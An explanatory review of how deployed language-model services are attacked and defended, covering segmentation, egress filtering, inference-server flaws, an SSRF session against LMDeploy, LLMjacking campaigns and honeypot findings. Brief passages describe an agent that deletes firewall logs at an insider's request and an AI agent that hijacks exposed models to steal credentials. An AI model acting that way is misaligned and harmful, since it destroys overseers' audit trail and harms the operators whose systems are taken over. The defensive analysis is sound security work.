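# Network segmentation, patching, rate limiting and audit logging for deployed large language model services

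## What a deployed language model service consists of and how it is attacked

A large language model is a program that takes text, such as a question, a document or a piece of code, and computes a likely continuation, a fragment at a time. Organisations run such models as network services for their staff or customers, much as they run databases and mail servers. Some rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and operate only the software around it. Others download a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and run it on their own graphics processors (GPUs). Either way, outsiders want the operator's expensive computing power, which is often on a machine connected to internal data.

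Most of these defences are older than language models. Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. Patching removes known software flaws. Rate limits cap how much one caller may consume in a period, and audit logs keep a protected record of who did what, when and with what result. Language models complicate these defences because one request can require a thousand times as much computation as the next, and because deployments tend to give one machine access to many valuable assets.

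### The path of one request

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for handling a request. When an employee types a question into the company's chat page, the browser sends it with proof that the employee has signed in. The service checks that proof, finds the account it belongs to, and checks the account's permissions and remaining allowance before running the model. It returns the answer whole or in fragments as the model produces them, and records the usage against the account. A program that calls the service goes through much the same steps, but uses an API key (a long secret string) instead of a login.

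The two main pieces of software are the inference server and the gateway. An inference server, such as vLLM, Ollama or LMDeploy, loads the model onto GPUs and generates the answers. A gateway stands in front of one or more models, checks callers, holds the keys to outside providers, applies limits and forwards requests. Small installations often have no gateway. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the container management system Kubernetes, describes a typical case in which a chat page called Open WebUI passes prompts straight to Ollama. Kubernetes shows every component as healthy because it tracks whether the containers run. It cannot determine whether a prompt should go through or an answer contains a password. CNCF recommends a policy layer between Open WebUI and Ollama, and lists LiteLLM and Kong AI Gateway among the products that can serve as one.

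### Tokens, the two stages of inference and the KV cache

The inference server first splits each request into tokens, which are often pieces of words. Providers bill by the token. Rate limits also need to count tokens, because a request may contain ten of them or a hundred thousand.

The work then falls into two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and computes for each token a set of intermediate numbers (keys and values) that every later token will need. In the second, decoding, it produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again, until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. Recomputing the keys and values at each step would be hugely wasteful, so the server keeps them in GPU memory. That store is the KV cache. In most models it grows by a fixed amount per token:

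bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

For each token in a running request, the server's key-value cache stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and servers usually store each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens occupies 1 GiB, and one that fills the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens occupies 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights. A GPU with 80 GB of memory has perhaps 55 GiB left for the cache after the weights and some working space, which is room for 55 of the shorter conversations or three of the longest. A cap of ten simultaneous requests per caller would therefore protect this server against short requests but not long ones.

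Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. It includes the wait in the queue and all of prefill, so it increases with prompt length and load. Once the cache is full, new requests wait, and the delay grows for all users, including those who asked for a one-line answer.

Cache space is scarce, and the cache can also reveal confidential data. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack in which one customer of a shared server reconstructs another customer's prompts from patterns of cache access.

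### What sits beside the path

An attacker who reaches the inference server may have little interest in the model. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) counts the weights among the particularly critical components, which is right for a company that trained or fine-tuned its own model on private data. But an operator running an unmodified public model loses nothing if the weights are stolen, so the main concern is the systems around the model.

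Many services attach a retrieval database, which stores the organisation's documents so that the software can add relevant passages to the prompt. Many also attach tools, which are functions the model can use to query a database, send a message or run code. These tools need their own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that user prompts, retrieval data and API keys accumulate in one system and make it an attractive target. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a real installation of Flowise, a tool for building chatbot workflows, that anyone could open without a login. It displayed the business's workflows and a list of its stored credentials. Flowise hid the secret values, but a visitor could still have used the credentials through the connected tools.

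The log store belongs on the list too. If it keeps prompts and answers, it holds a copy of any confidential information users pasted into the chat page.

Attackers can also target a service's management interfaces. In their 2025 survey, Hou and colleagues collected 158 documented API endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts a command) from 15 deployment frameworks. Only 23 generate text or chat. Another 28 load, list, inspect or delete models, 19 handle files, and 16 control interactive programming sessions and clusters. Ollama offers generation and management on the same port and requires no login for either. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, published on a personal blog, insecurestack (2026) confirmed on their own server that a request without credentials deletes a model. The same interface lets a stranger create a model with instructions they choose, which could change what legitimate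 users receive without any visible fault.

### Intrusion, unauthorised use and exhaustion

Intrusion means an outsider gains control of a machine or access to data. The first compromised machine is seldom the goal, and moving from it to others is called lateral movement. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component in a customer-support system and, because nothing separates the system's parts, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

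In unauthorised use, an attacker runs their own work on the victim's model or with the victim's keys, leaving the machines intact. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, by analogy with cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills. Some intruders want a model that nobody can trace to them. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three separate operators who, between March and May 2026, used the lab's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, as the model behind hacking and reverse-engineering tools.

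Other attackers want to resell model access. Willison (2026) describes a market for discounted access that draws on free trials, unprotected support bots and sometimes stolen credit cards. In their 2026 paper on freeloading, Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that repackage the free access of chat sites and coding tools as an independent API, 93% of them created that year. On 304 of the 1,588 access routes they traced, the software selects or rotates accounts. Per-account limits do not catch this, because each account can stay within its own allowance while total use far exceeds what one user is allowed.

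Exhaustion can cause denial of service, which makes the service slow or unavailable, or denial of wallet, which drives up the bill whether or not the service goes down. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups both under "Unbounded Consumption" in its top ten for language model applications. Exhaustion can also happen without an attacker. In another of the Australian agency's scenarios, a small flaw makes a group of AI agents replan and hand tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources.

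The categories overlap in practice. All successful LLMjacking consumes the victim's capacity or budget, and it can also turn into intrusion. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

An operator choosing among controls needs to know which part of the problem each one addresses.

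| Control | What it mainly lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication at the gateway | Chance of an attack succeeding | Strangers' requests stop before they reach the model |
| Segmentation | Reach; also chance, where it takes a server off the public internet | A compromised machine can contact only the few others on its list |
| Egress filtering (restricting outgoing connections) | Reach | The intruder has trouble sending data out or fetching further software |
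| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Reach and duration | A stolen key opens one system and soon expires |
| Scanning and patching | Chance | Known flaws disappear before someone uses them |
| Limits on requests, tokens and spending | Reach, in capacity and money | One caller can consume only so much |
| Audit logs with alerts | Duration and cost of investigation | The operator notices sooner and can reconstruct what happened |

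Rate limits do very little against intrusion, because an attacker with a working exploit may need only one request. Audit logs do not prevent attacks by themselves. Authentication does not stop an attacker who has stolen a valid key.

### How exposed these services are

Most of the measurements concern Ollama, which is popular and easy for scanners to recognise. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and it requires no login in either case. (Ollama's own documentation, cited in Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), contradicts Hou, Han and colleagues, who describe it as public by default.) The maintainers have declined to add authentication and tell users to put a proxy server in front. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open instances, which shows that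 thousands do not follow this advice. The count doesn't support the report's conclusion that nobody does, because it leaves out careful operators.

The largest study is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations, while 36% of hosts were seen only once.

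Single-day scans find far fewer hosts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 on one day in September 2025. This is consistent with the long study, whose 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day. Since a host may appear more than once in a day, the average number of distinct hosts online at a time cannot have exceeded that. The long study's total is higher because it includes every host seen at any point during the study. Changing addresses probably inflate that total further, because 56% of the hosts were on networks of the kind that consumer internet providers run. Those providers often reassign addresses, so one home computer can be counted as several hosts. The 23,000 is the more useful number for estimating how many servers an attacker can rely on from week to week.

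Snapshots also differ from one another. Censys noticed that many of the hosts it found, mostly at Amazon, ran dozens of unrelated services, which suggests honeypots, and removing them halved the count to 10,600. More than a quarter of the instances were not on Ollama's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. The choice of search engine affects the count even more. When insecurestack repeated a query that Cisco had run on the search engine Shodan, the result had risen from 1,139 hosts in September 2025 to over 25,000 by April 2026. Better indexing probably explains most of this 22-fold increase, because Censys had found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,139. insecurestack argues that better indexing cannot explain it. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) provides firmer evidence of growth, reporting a rise of more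 than 60% over nine months in exposures of AI tools in general.

Not every reachable server is usable. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 instances in its sample, and about 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. Marr's team found its targets through host names that suggested AI and got an answer from 1,652 of just over 5,200, or 31%. The samples differ too much to support Marr's claim of an upward trend.

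SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool use, and rates the combination of tools and missing authentication as the most severe risk in its data. The advertisement comes from metadata about what the installed models support, and means only that a model can produce a tool request in the right format. An outside scan cannot show whether any program carries out the request, or with what privileges, so nobody knows how many of these hosts are connected to dangerous tools.

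Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found evidence of strangers getting into open Ollama servers. Rapid7 scanned the servers on 10 November 2026 and looked at their lists of installed models. On 4,209 of 7,675 servers (54.8%), it found signs of outside access, such as marker names that a stranger had left behind or models loaded from a bare internet address. A marker proves that somebody could write to the server, but doesn't show whether they did anything else.

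### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In the best-documented LLMjacking campaign, attackers sold access to model servers they had found open on the internet. Honeypots run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day by the company's figures. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes three stages: scanning, validation and sale. Automated scanners search the internet for model servers that require no login. Within two to eight hours on average, other machines test these servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the available models and assessing the quality of the answers. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the regular price.

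In their full report, Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers, not just this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. Those servers can give direct access to file systems, databases and command lines, so Cohen and Fogel read the campaign as preparation for lateral movement.

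A session is not necessarily a theft. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, set up 14 decoys in late October 2026 and logged 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, about 1,100 per decoy per day. Around three quarters of the requests were only for taking inventory, and about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Much of that generation was also a test. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found the title question in honeypot logs and interprets it as a way to find open models to use.

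The honeypots show how quickly attacks on an exposed server can begin. Lenhard's received its first malicious request within five hours, so even a server opened for a single afternoon can be attacked. Because decoys are open on purpose, they cannot measure how much a login or a limit would have helped. Cohen and Fogel, whose company sells protection, write that authentication eliminates opportunistic attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable inference from how the scanners choose their targets, but they did not test it.

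### The official guidance

The nearest thing to an official statement of these controls is a document that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announced it on 15 April 2024. The document is meant for organisations that run other developers' models on their own premises or in a private cloud.

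Most of the advice would suit any sensitive server. The agencies advise operators to configure firewalls to allow only listed connections, run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, require authentication on every exposed API, and keep the weights encrypted in a separate zone. Logs should cover inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with backups that nobody can alter. The agencies also recommend a way to cut all inbound connections at once in a major incident, which is much easier to build beforehand than to improvise.

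The document covers resource exhaustion only briefly. NSA and its partners tell operators to watch for high-frequency or repetitive inputs as possible signs of compromise, but they don't propose a cap on requests, tokens or spending. The passage on regular updates deals with new versions of the model and sets no deadline for patching the inference server. The agencies report no measurements of how much any control reduces attacks, so the guidance is supported only by expert agreement.

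Two later publications extend it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) introduced joint advice on protecting the data that AI systems train on and use. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced the agentic AI guidance, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres. This guidance covers systems in which a model plans and acts through tools, and it does mention exhaustion, including "sponge" attacks that deliberately consume computing power, memory or API calls. It recommends segmentation to limit the damage when an agent fails, a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, and denying agents write access to logs. It illustrates the risk of such access with a patching agent that has broad write access to a company's devices. When a malicious insider asks the agent to install an update and clean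 up the firewall logs, it does both.

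## Dividing the network and restricting outgoing traffic

On many office and cloud networks, a machine can open a connection to nearly every other machine, whether or not it needs to. An intruder who takes over one machine can then try to attack the others. To segment the network, the operator lists the necessary connections, places the components in zones, blocks all other connections, and tests the result from inside each zone. The operator makes the list first because blocking traffic before understanding it tends to break the service and lead to broad exceptions added in a hurry.

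### Zones and allowed flows

A company might run its own chat service on nine machines in six zones. The public entry zone holds a reverse proxy, which accepts users' connections and passes their requests on to the gateway. The gateway has its own zone. The inference zone holds two GPU servers, each with a full copy of the model. The data and tools zone holds the retrieval database, a customer database and a tool runner, which carries out the model's tool requests. The management zone has one host, from which administrators log in to the other machines and install updates and model weights. The sixth zone holds a log server.

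On a flat network, each of the nine machines can open a connection to the other eight. That makes 9 × 8 = 72 pairs, counting each direction separately, of which the service needs 21.

| From | To | Purpose | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse proxy | Gateway | Users' requests | 1 |
| Gateway | Both inference servers | Generating answers | 2 |
| Gateway | Retrieval database | Finding documents | 1 |
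| Gateway | Tool runner | Tool requests | 1 |
| Tool runner | Customer database | Read-only queries | 1 |
| Management host | All machines except the log server | Administration, updates, model weights | 7 |
| All other machines | Log server | Sending log entries | 8 |
| Total | | | 21 |

The firewall should also restrict each row to one port (a numbered entry point for one service), because a flat network leaves all 65,535 open. A separate short list should cover connections to and from the internet. Users reach the proxy, administrators reach the management host through the company's VPN, and the management host downloads software and models from a few named sources. The other machines need no internet access, except the gateway if it forwards some requests to an outside provider.

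The drop from 72 pairs to 21 understates the benefit, because management and logging account for 15 of the 21. An intruder on an inference server could contact eight machines on the flat network, but can now contact only the log server, on the one port that accepts log entries.

Direct connections are only part of the risk, since an intruder can take over a second machine and continue from there. In the worst case, where every allowed connection lets the intruder take over the machine at the other end, chains of connections link 27 of the 72 pairs. If an administrator then adds a rule that lets the log server log in to the management host to collect its files, chains link all 72 pairs again. Every machine can contact the log server, which can now contact the management host, which can contact the remaining machines. Rules that lead out of the log zone or into the management zone therefore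 deserve the closest review.

### Testing from inside each zone

With nine machines, the operator can test all 72 pairs by logging in to each machine and trying to connect to the other eight. Any connection that succeeds but is not in the table is a hole in the segmentation. The test should also cover outgoing connections to the internet, since many firewalls block incoming traffic by default but allow all outgoing traffic.

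Larger networks have too many pairs for this. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes testing a random sample and defines "segmentedness" as the share of machine pairs that policy prevents from communicating. The number of pairs M needed for a 95% confidence interval of ±e is

M = 1.96² / (4e²)

For a margin of 0.1 this gives 96.04, so 97 pairs are enough, whether the network has a thousand machines or a hundred thousand. A margin of 0.05 requires 385 pairs. For each pair, the tester sends a ping and tries web ports 80 and 443 and the name-lookup port 53, and counts the pair as connected if anything succeeds. An operator of language models should add the ports that inference servers and databases use, because Dube's suggested tests would miss an open Ollama server on its usual port, 11434, if a firewall blocked the ping and the other three ports.

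The measure is better for tracking change than for judging safety. It ignores direction, ports and routes through several machines, as Dube acknowledges. In the nine-machine example, 21 of the 36 undirected pairs can communicate, so segmentedness is only 0.42, although an intruder on an inference server can contact just one machine. Even with a perfect score, where none of the 97 tests succeeds, Dube's calculation gives 95% certainty only that fewer than 1.5% of pairs are open, and it assumes beforehand that about 1% are. Without that assumption, the limit is about 3%. In a network of 10,000 machines, 1.5% is 750,000 open pairs, and the intruder may need only one. Random sampling can reveal that a network is becoming less segmented, but the operator still has to test the routes into the inference and management zones one by one.

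### Choosing what enforces the rules

Cloud providers offer security groups, which are lists of allowed connections attached to each virtual machine. A rule can name another group instead of an address, so a rule that lets the gateway contact the inference servers still works when machines are replaced. On Amazon's cloud, a new security group blocks all incoming connections and allows all outgoing ones, so an operator who sets only incoming rules leaves outgoing traffic unrestricted.

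In Kubernetes, every pod (a group of containers that run together) can contact every other pod until someone writes a network policy. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the pod can send only the traffic that its policies allow. Name lookups must be allowed too, and forgetting them is a common reason why a first attempt breaks the service. The cluster's network plugin enforces policies, and if it doesn't support them, Kubernetes accepts them without warning but no traffic is blocked. This failure is worse because only a test from inside a pod will reveal it. Standard policies also identify outside destinations by address range, which is awkward for a model provider whose addresses change. Sending this traffic through an outbound proxy that filters by name solves the problem.

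Both mechanisms filter connections between machines, but an intruder with a stolen cloud credential can bypass them by using the cloud provider's public interface to read storage or start machines. Putting the inference servers in a separate cloud account limits this, because credentials from one account don't work in another unless someone has granted them access. Physical separation, with dedicated machines and no network route to anything else, gives the strongest protection, since a mistyped firewall rule cannot undo it. It is also the least convenient option, because every update and new model must be installed by hand or sent through one closely monitored link. For a small service on rented machines, a separate account plus security groups or network policies is a sensible starting point.

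### What inference servers leave open

vLLM's *Security*, a page of the project's documentation, is unusually frank about how much the software depends on the network around it. Large models often run across several GPU machines, which exchange intermediate results and parts of the KV cache. vLLM does not protect any of this traffic by default. Much of it relies on the distributed features of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checking who is calling. This affects single machines too. vLLM uses the same PyTorch component there, and by default it listens on every network interface.

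A setting meant to restrict a service to a private address may have no effect. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in vLLM's transfer of KV caches that lets an attacker take control of the server by sending malicious data. The developers meant this interface to listen only on a private address that the operator specifies, but PyTorch ignored that address and listened on all of them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes another connection between vLLM machines, which sends any client that can reach the port the same data as the secondary servers. In both cases, a firewall that allowed only the GPU machines to connect to one another would have blocked outsiders.

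OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a flaw that allows code execution on multi-machine clusters that use vLLM's old V0 engine. The developers decided not to fix it because the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the repair would have been invasive. They told users to keep such clusters on a secure network instead. Moving to the newer V1 engine, which does not have the flaw, is safer.

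Isolating the GPU machines does not protect them from one another. An intruder who controls one can read or alter its traffic with the others. Operators who cannot accept this risk need to encrypt the traffic separately, for example with IPsec. vLLM can use Ray to distribute work over a cluster, and Ray by design lets anyone who can submit work run code on all the cluster's machines. vLLM therefore treats the cluster as a single trust domain and recommends putting it on an isolated network segment. By default, vLLM also copies nearly all environment variables from the main process to the workers, including any access keys stored there. Two customers who must not see each other's data should not share a cluster.

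vLLM's ordinary web interface also needs a filter, because its optional API key protects only routes whose paths begin with certain prefixes, such as /v1. Without a key, a caller can still use /invocations to run the model, /pause to stop generation, /abort_requests to cancel other users' requests and, on some deployments, /update_weights to change the model. The documentation lists one route, /inference/v1/generate, as both protected and unprotected. A reverse proxy that forwards only the routes users need can close these gaps, but a firewall is also needed to stop anyone from bypassing the proxy. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, a second way for programs to call the server, has no authentication or encryption and uses its own port, so a filter on web routes does not cover it.

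Tools that run code need stricter network rules than the model does. vLLM's demonstration code interpreter takes Python code that the model writes and runs it in a Docker container, which by default may be able to reach the local network and the cloud's credential service. Text in a prompt or retrieved document can influence this code, so the operator should treat it as if a stranger had submitted it. The container should have no network access, or only the connections its tool needs.

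### When the server fetches an address for a stranger

Many models accept images, and a request may contain a web address from which the inference server downloads the image. If the server accepts any address, an outsider can make it contact systems that only internal machines can reach. This is called server-side request forgery. Firewalls at the edge of the network do not stop this attack, because the forged request starts inside the network.

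The most valuable target is usually the cloud's metadata service, which each virtual machine can reach at 169.254.169.254. It supplies the machine's settings and, if the machine has a cloud role, temporary credentials for that role.

An attack of this kind reached a decoy running the inference server LMDeploy on 22 April 2026, about half a day after a public advisory described the flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reconstructs the session from the decoy's records. The attacker sent ten requests from one address in Hong Kong over eight and a half minutes. Sysdig, which sells detection software, also recommends several controls. The table matches each request to a rule that would have stopped it.

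| Time (UTC) | Request | Rule that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | Image address pointing to the cloud credential service | Require version 2 of the metadata service |
| 03:37:45 | Image address pointing to Redis, a data store, on the same machine | Accept images only from listed domains; keep Redis out of the server's reach |
| 03:41:07 | Image address at an outside callback service | Block outgoing connections to unlisted destinations |
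| By 03:41:58 | The home page and the list of available routes (two requests) | Forward only listed routes |
| By 03:41:58 | Chat request to a second model, without an image | Require a login at the gateway |
| 03:42:35 | Command to disconnect part of a model cluster | Forward only listed routes |
| 03:43:17 to 03:43:53 | Image addresses for a second web service, a MySQL database and port 80 on the same machine (three requests) | Same as for Redis |

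Version 2 of Amazon's metadata service stops the first request because it requires a session token. LMDeploy's image loader can only send fetch requests, and obtaining the token takes a different type of request. Sysdig considers this the most cost-effective control against such flaws. It also recommends limiting the service's replies to one network hop, which keeps them from reaching containers on the usual internal bridge. Amazon's security groups would not have helped, because they do not filter traffic to the metadata service. The credentials matter because GPU machines often have broad roles, sometimes with permission to switch into other accounts, which would defeat the purpose of separating the accounts.

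Four requests targeted services on the inference server itself. Traffic from a machine to itself never passes through a firewall between zones, so no flow table can stop it. The operator has to move those services elsewhere, run the inference server in a container with its own isolated network, or restrict the addresses the server will fetch. Passwords on Redis and MySQL prevent an attacker from using them, but the attacker can still learn that they exist.

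The attacker learned from the callback whether the server would fetch an address of their choice and could contact the internet. A check that rejects only internal addresses would have allowed the request, because the callback service has an ordinary public address. Egress filtering blocks the connection, but the server may look up the host name first, and the lookup alone can reach a name server that the attacker controls. The inference zone should therefore use a resolver that answers only for listed names.

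A rule allowing the inference server to accept connections only from the gateway would have prevented the whole session. But six of the ten requests were ordinary chat requests with an image address, which a gateway would forward for any customer with a valid login. A public service therefore needs the inner rules as well.

vLLM has had the same kind of flaw. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) argues against leaving the filtering to software that coordinates several servers, since it cannot easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those that a user has caused. That objection loses most of its force if the inference server has no reason to contact the outside, for example because administrators install the weights from the management host. vLLM now has an option that limits image downloads to listed domains. Operators should also turn off redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise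 send the server on to an internal address. A cleaner design is to download images on a small separate machine without credentials or internal access, which then passes the image data to the model.

Sysdig's record is good evidence of what an attacker tried, but not of damage, because there was no real company behind the honeypot. Sysdig also goes beyond the log when it interprets the last three requests as a scripted scan because they fell within 36 seconds. The gaps of 19 and 17 seconds would have given a person enough time to type them.

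### A server with no network at all

The French security company Synacktiv built a server on which most of that attack would have failed. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes the set-up, which lets several teams use a model on confidential material. The machines have no internet access. The inference program, llama.cpp, runs in a container with no network connection, even to other programs on the same machine.

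Requests reach the container through a Unix socket, a file through which two programs on one computer exchange data. File permissions determine who may open it. The web server nginx runs outside the container and forwards 11 combinations of HTTP method and path, such as those for chat requests and health checks, and refuses everything else. The list is strict partly because a llama.cpp route called /slots used to expose all the prompts in progress. nginx accepts connections only from the same machine, so users reach it through an encrypted SSH connection that passes through a bastion, a hardened login server.

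If this server had a flaw like LMDeploy's, an attacker could not use it to reach a credential service, a database or the internet. The attacker would also have to get through the bastion before sending the server a request.

Each team has its own GPU, which costs about €9,000 and holds the roughly 60 GiB of weights plus four separate conversations of up to 126,000 tokens. Synacktiv also replaced CUDA, Nvidia's usual software for computing on GPUs, with Vulkan. CUDA needs a memory-management device that all GPUs in the machine share, and Senges feared that a flaw in it could expose one team's data to another. In the company's benchmark, CUDA was 2 to 9% faster at processing prompts and 0.2% faster at generating answers, so the extra separation reduced speed only slightly.

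Senges acknowledges several limits of the design. The containers share the operating system's kernel. Virtual machines would separate the teams better but would be slower and harder to maintain. All GPUs still share one control device. The first version also leaves out retrieval, tools and agents, each of which will need connections that the present design forbids. The article describes a build and reports no attack on it, so the benefit is inferred from the design rather than shown by a test.

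### Slowing down the theft of weights

Blocking unlisted destinations does not help if the intruder can send data through a listed one. A bandwidth cap limits how much leaves in a given time, whatever the destination. It works best for large files, and model weights are among the largest files a company owns. The minimum time for a transfer is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / rate in bits per second

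Sending one terabyte out of the network takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 Gbit/s and 800,000 seconds (9.3 days) at 10 Mbit/s. A cap on outgoing bandwidth prevents theft only if someone notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes, so the cap needs an alert.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights, as part of a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. Setting the limits has already forced the company to find out which data was leaving its internal systems and why.

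In the full report, Anthropic calls the control experimental and says that it may eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to others. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, but excludes state attackers who target the company specifically and insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic's account shows that a large developer considers the method workable, but not how well it works, because the company publishes neither the caps nor any test of them.

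A small service can set a tight cap because text takes little bandwidth. If 100 users receive answers at the same time, at 50 tokens a second each and 250 bytes per token with formatting, the total is 1.25 megabytes a second, or 10 Mbit/s. A large provider sends far more, so an intruder could hide a slow transfer in the normal traffic. The cap must also apply to the whole zone. If ten machines may each send 10 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls all ten can remove the terabyte in 22 hours.

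Smaller models can be copied out much faster. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 Mbit/s, the 60 GiB model on Synacktiv's server would take about 14 hours. For operators of public models, the cap is mainly useful for slowing the theft of documents. A 100 GB document store would take 22 hours, but a 100 MB customer list would take 80 seconds and an access key no noticeable time. Only destination rules and narrow permissions help protect items that small.

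### How much segmentation helps in ordinary networks

The evidence for segmentation comes from staged attacks, calculations on network maps, insurance claims and surveys. Segmentation vendors paid for much of it, and none of the studies below tested an LLM service.

The most concrete figures come from a 2022 ransomware exercise that the segmentation vendor Illumio paid the security testing company Bishop Fox to run. *Zero Trust Speeds Ransomware Response, Illumio-Bishop Fox Test Finds* (Fernandez, 2022) describes a test network of 15 Windows servers and a domain controller, which manages their accounts. One consultant attacked and another defended. With detection software alone, the attacker infected every host in 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to Illumio's *How Zero Trust Segmentation Stops Ransomware 4X Faster Than Detection and Response*. When the defender could impose segmentation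 after noticing the attack, they stopped it in 38 minutes. When the ports that ransomware commonly uses were already blocked, the time fell to 24 minutes, with two hosts compromised. When the applications were fully separated, it fell to 10 minutes, and the ransomware did not spread.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the times are weak evidence. They come from one pair of testers who worked for the same company, and they depend on the defender's speed as well as the network's design. In the 10-minute run, the attack ended when the defender cut the attacker's remote session. The attacker's remote-control program had already failed to connect. The segmentation rules Fernandez lists do not fully explain this failure, because they let every machine contact the internet on the usual web ports. The title of Illumio's article also misstates the result. The factor of four compares 10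 minutes with 38, and the 38-minute run already used Illumio's product. With detection alone, the defender never stopped the attack.

Security Boulevard's *Illumio and Bishop Fox Release First-of-its-kind Test Report* (2020) describes an earlier test by the same two companies. In that test, reaching a target was 4.5 times harder for an attacker among 100 separated workloads and 22 times harder among 1,000.

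Calculations on real networks support a more cautious view. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) compares the connections that two organisations allowed before and after microsegmentation, which sets separate rules for each application or workload. One author worked for ditno, which sells such software. Allowed connections fell by about 95% at both organisations, from 90,000 to 4,045 at a university with 300 hosts and from 56,644 to 3,007 at a care organisation with 238 hosts. But the number of pairs of hosts that an intruder could connect through a chain of machines fell by only 5.6% and 27.3%, respectively.

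As in the nine-machine example, the cause was shared services such as backup, name lookup and account management, which had connections to nearly everything and so rejoined the zones. Segmentation still gave the intruder more work, because a typical target was now two steps away instead of one, and each step is another chance to fail or be noticed. For the university, the researchers also calculated the risk to each host by combining the network rules with a vulnerability scan. That risk fell by only 20% on average, because segmentation had left the flaws in place.

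Basta and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of 60 to 90%, which leaves out the less favourable figures. They compared the two networks without attacking either, and they assumed that every host on the original network could reach every other host on every port, which is the worst possible starting point.

*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) simulated an intruder moving through a map of users, hosts and applications. At first, the intruder could compromise more than half of the hosts. Segmentation and hardening (more secure configuration) together greatly reduced that number, but the combined result does not show how much segmentation contributed.

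Insurance data has the advantage of recording real incidents. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Companies that did not automatically enforce secure settings were 5.58 times as likely to report an incident as those that did. None of the ten answers most strongly linked to fewer incidents concerned segmentation. This is weak evidence against segmentation, because segmentation mostly limits how far an intruder gets after breaking in, and the analysis counted incidents without considering how much they cost. The study also considered each control separately, so a control may look effective merely because well-run companies tend to have it.

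In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour, who both have ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, reviewed studies that measured the effects of security controls. They ranked attack surface management first and prompt patching second. Attack surface management means finding and reducing what outsiders can reach, so this ranking supports taking inference servers off the public internet more directly than it supports dividing the internal network.

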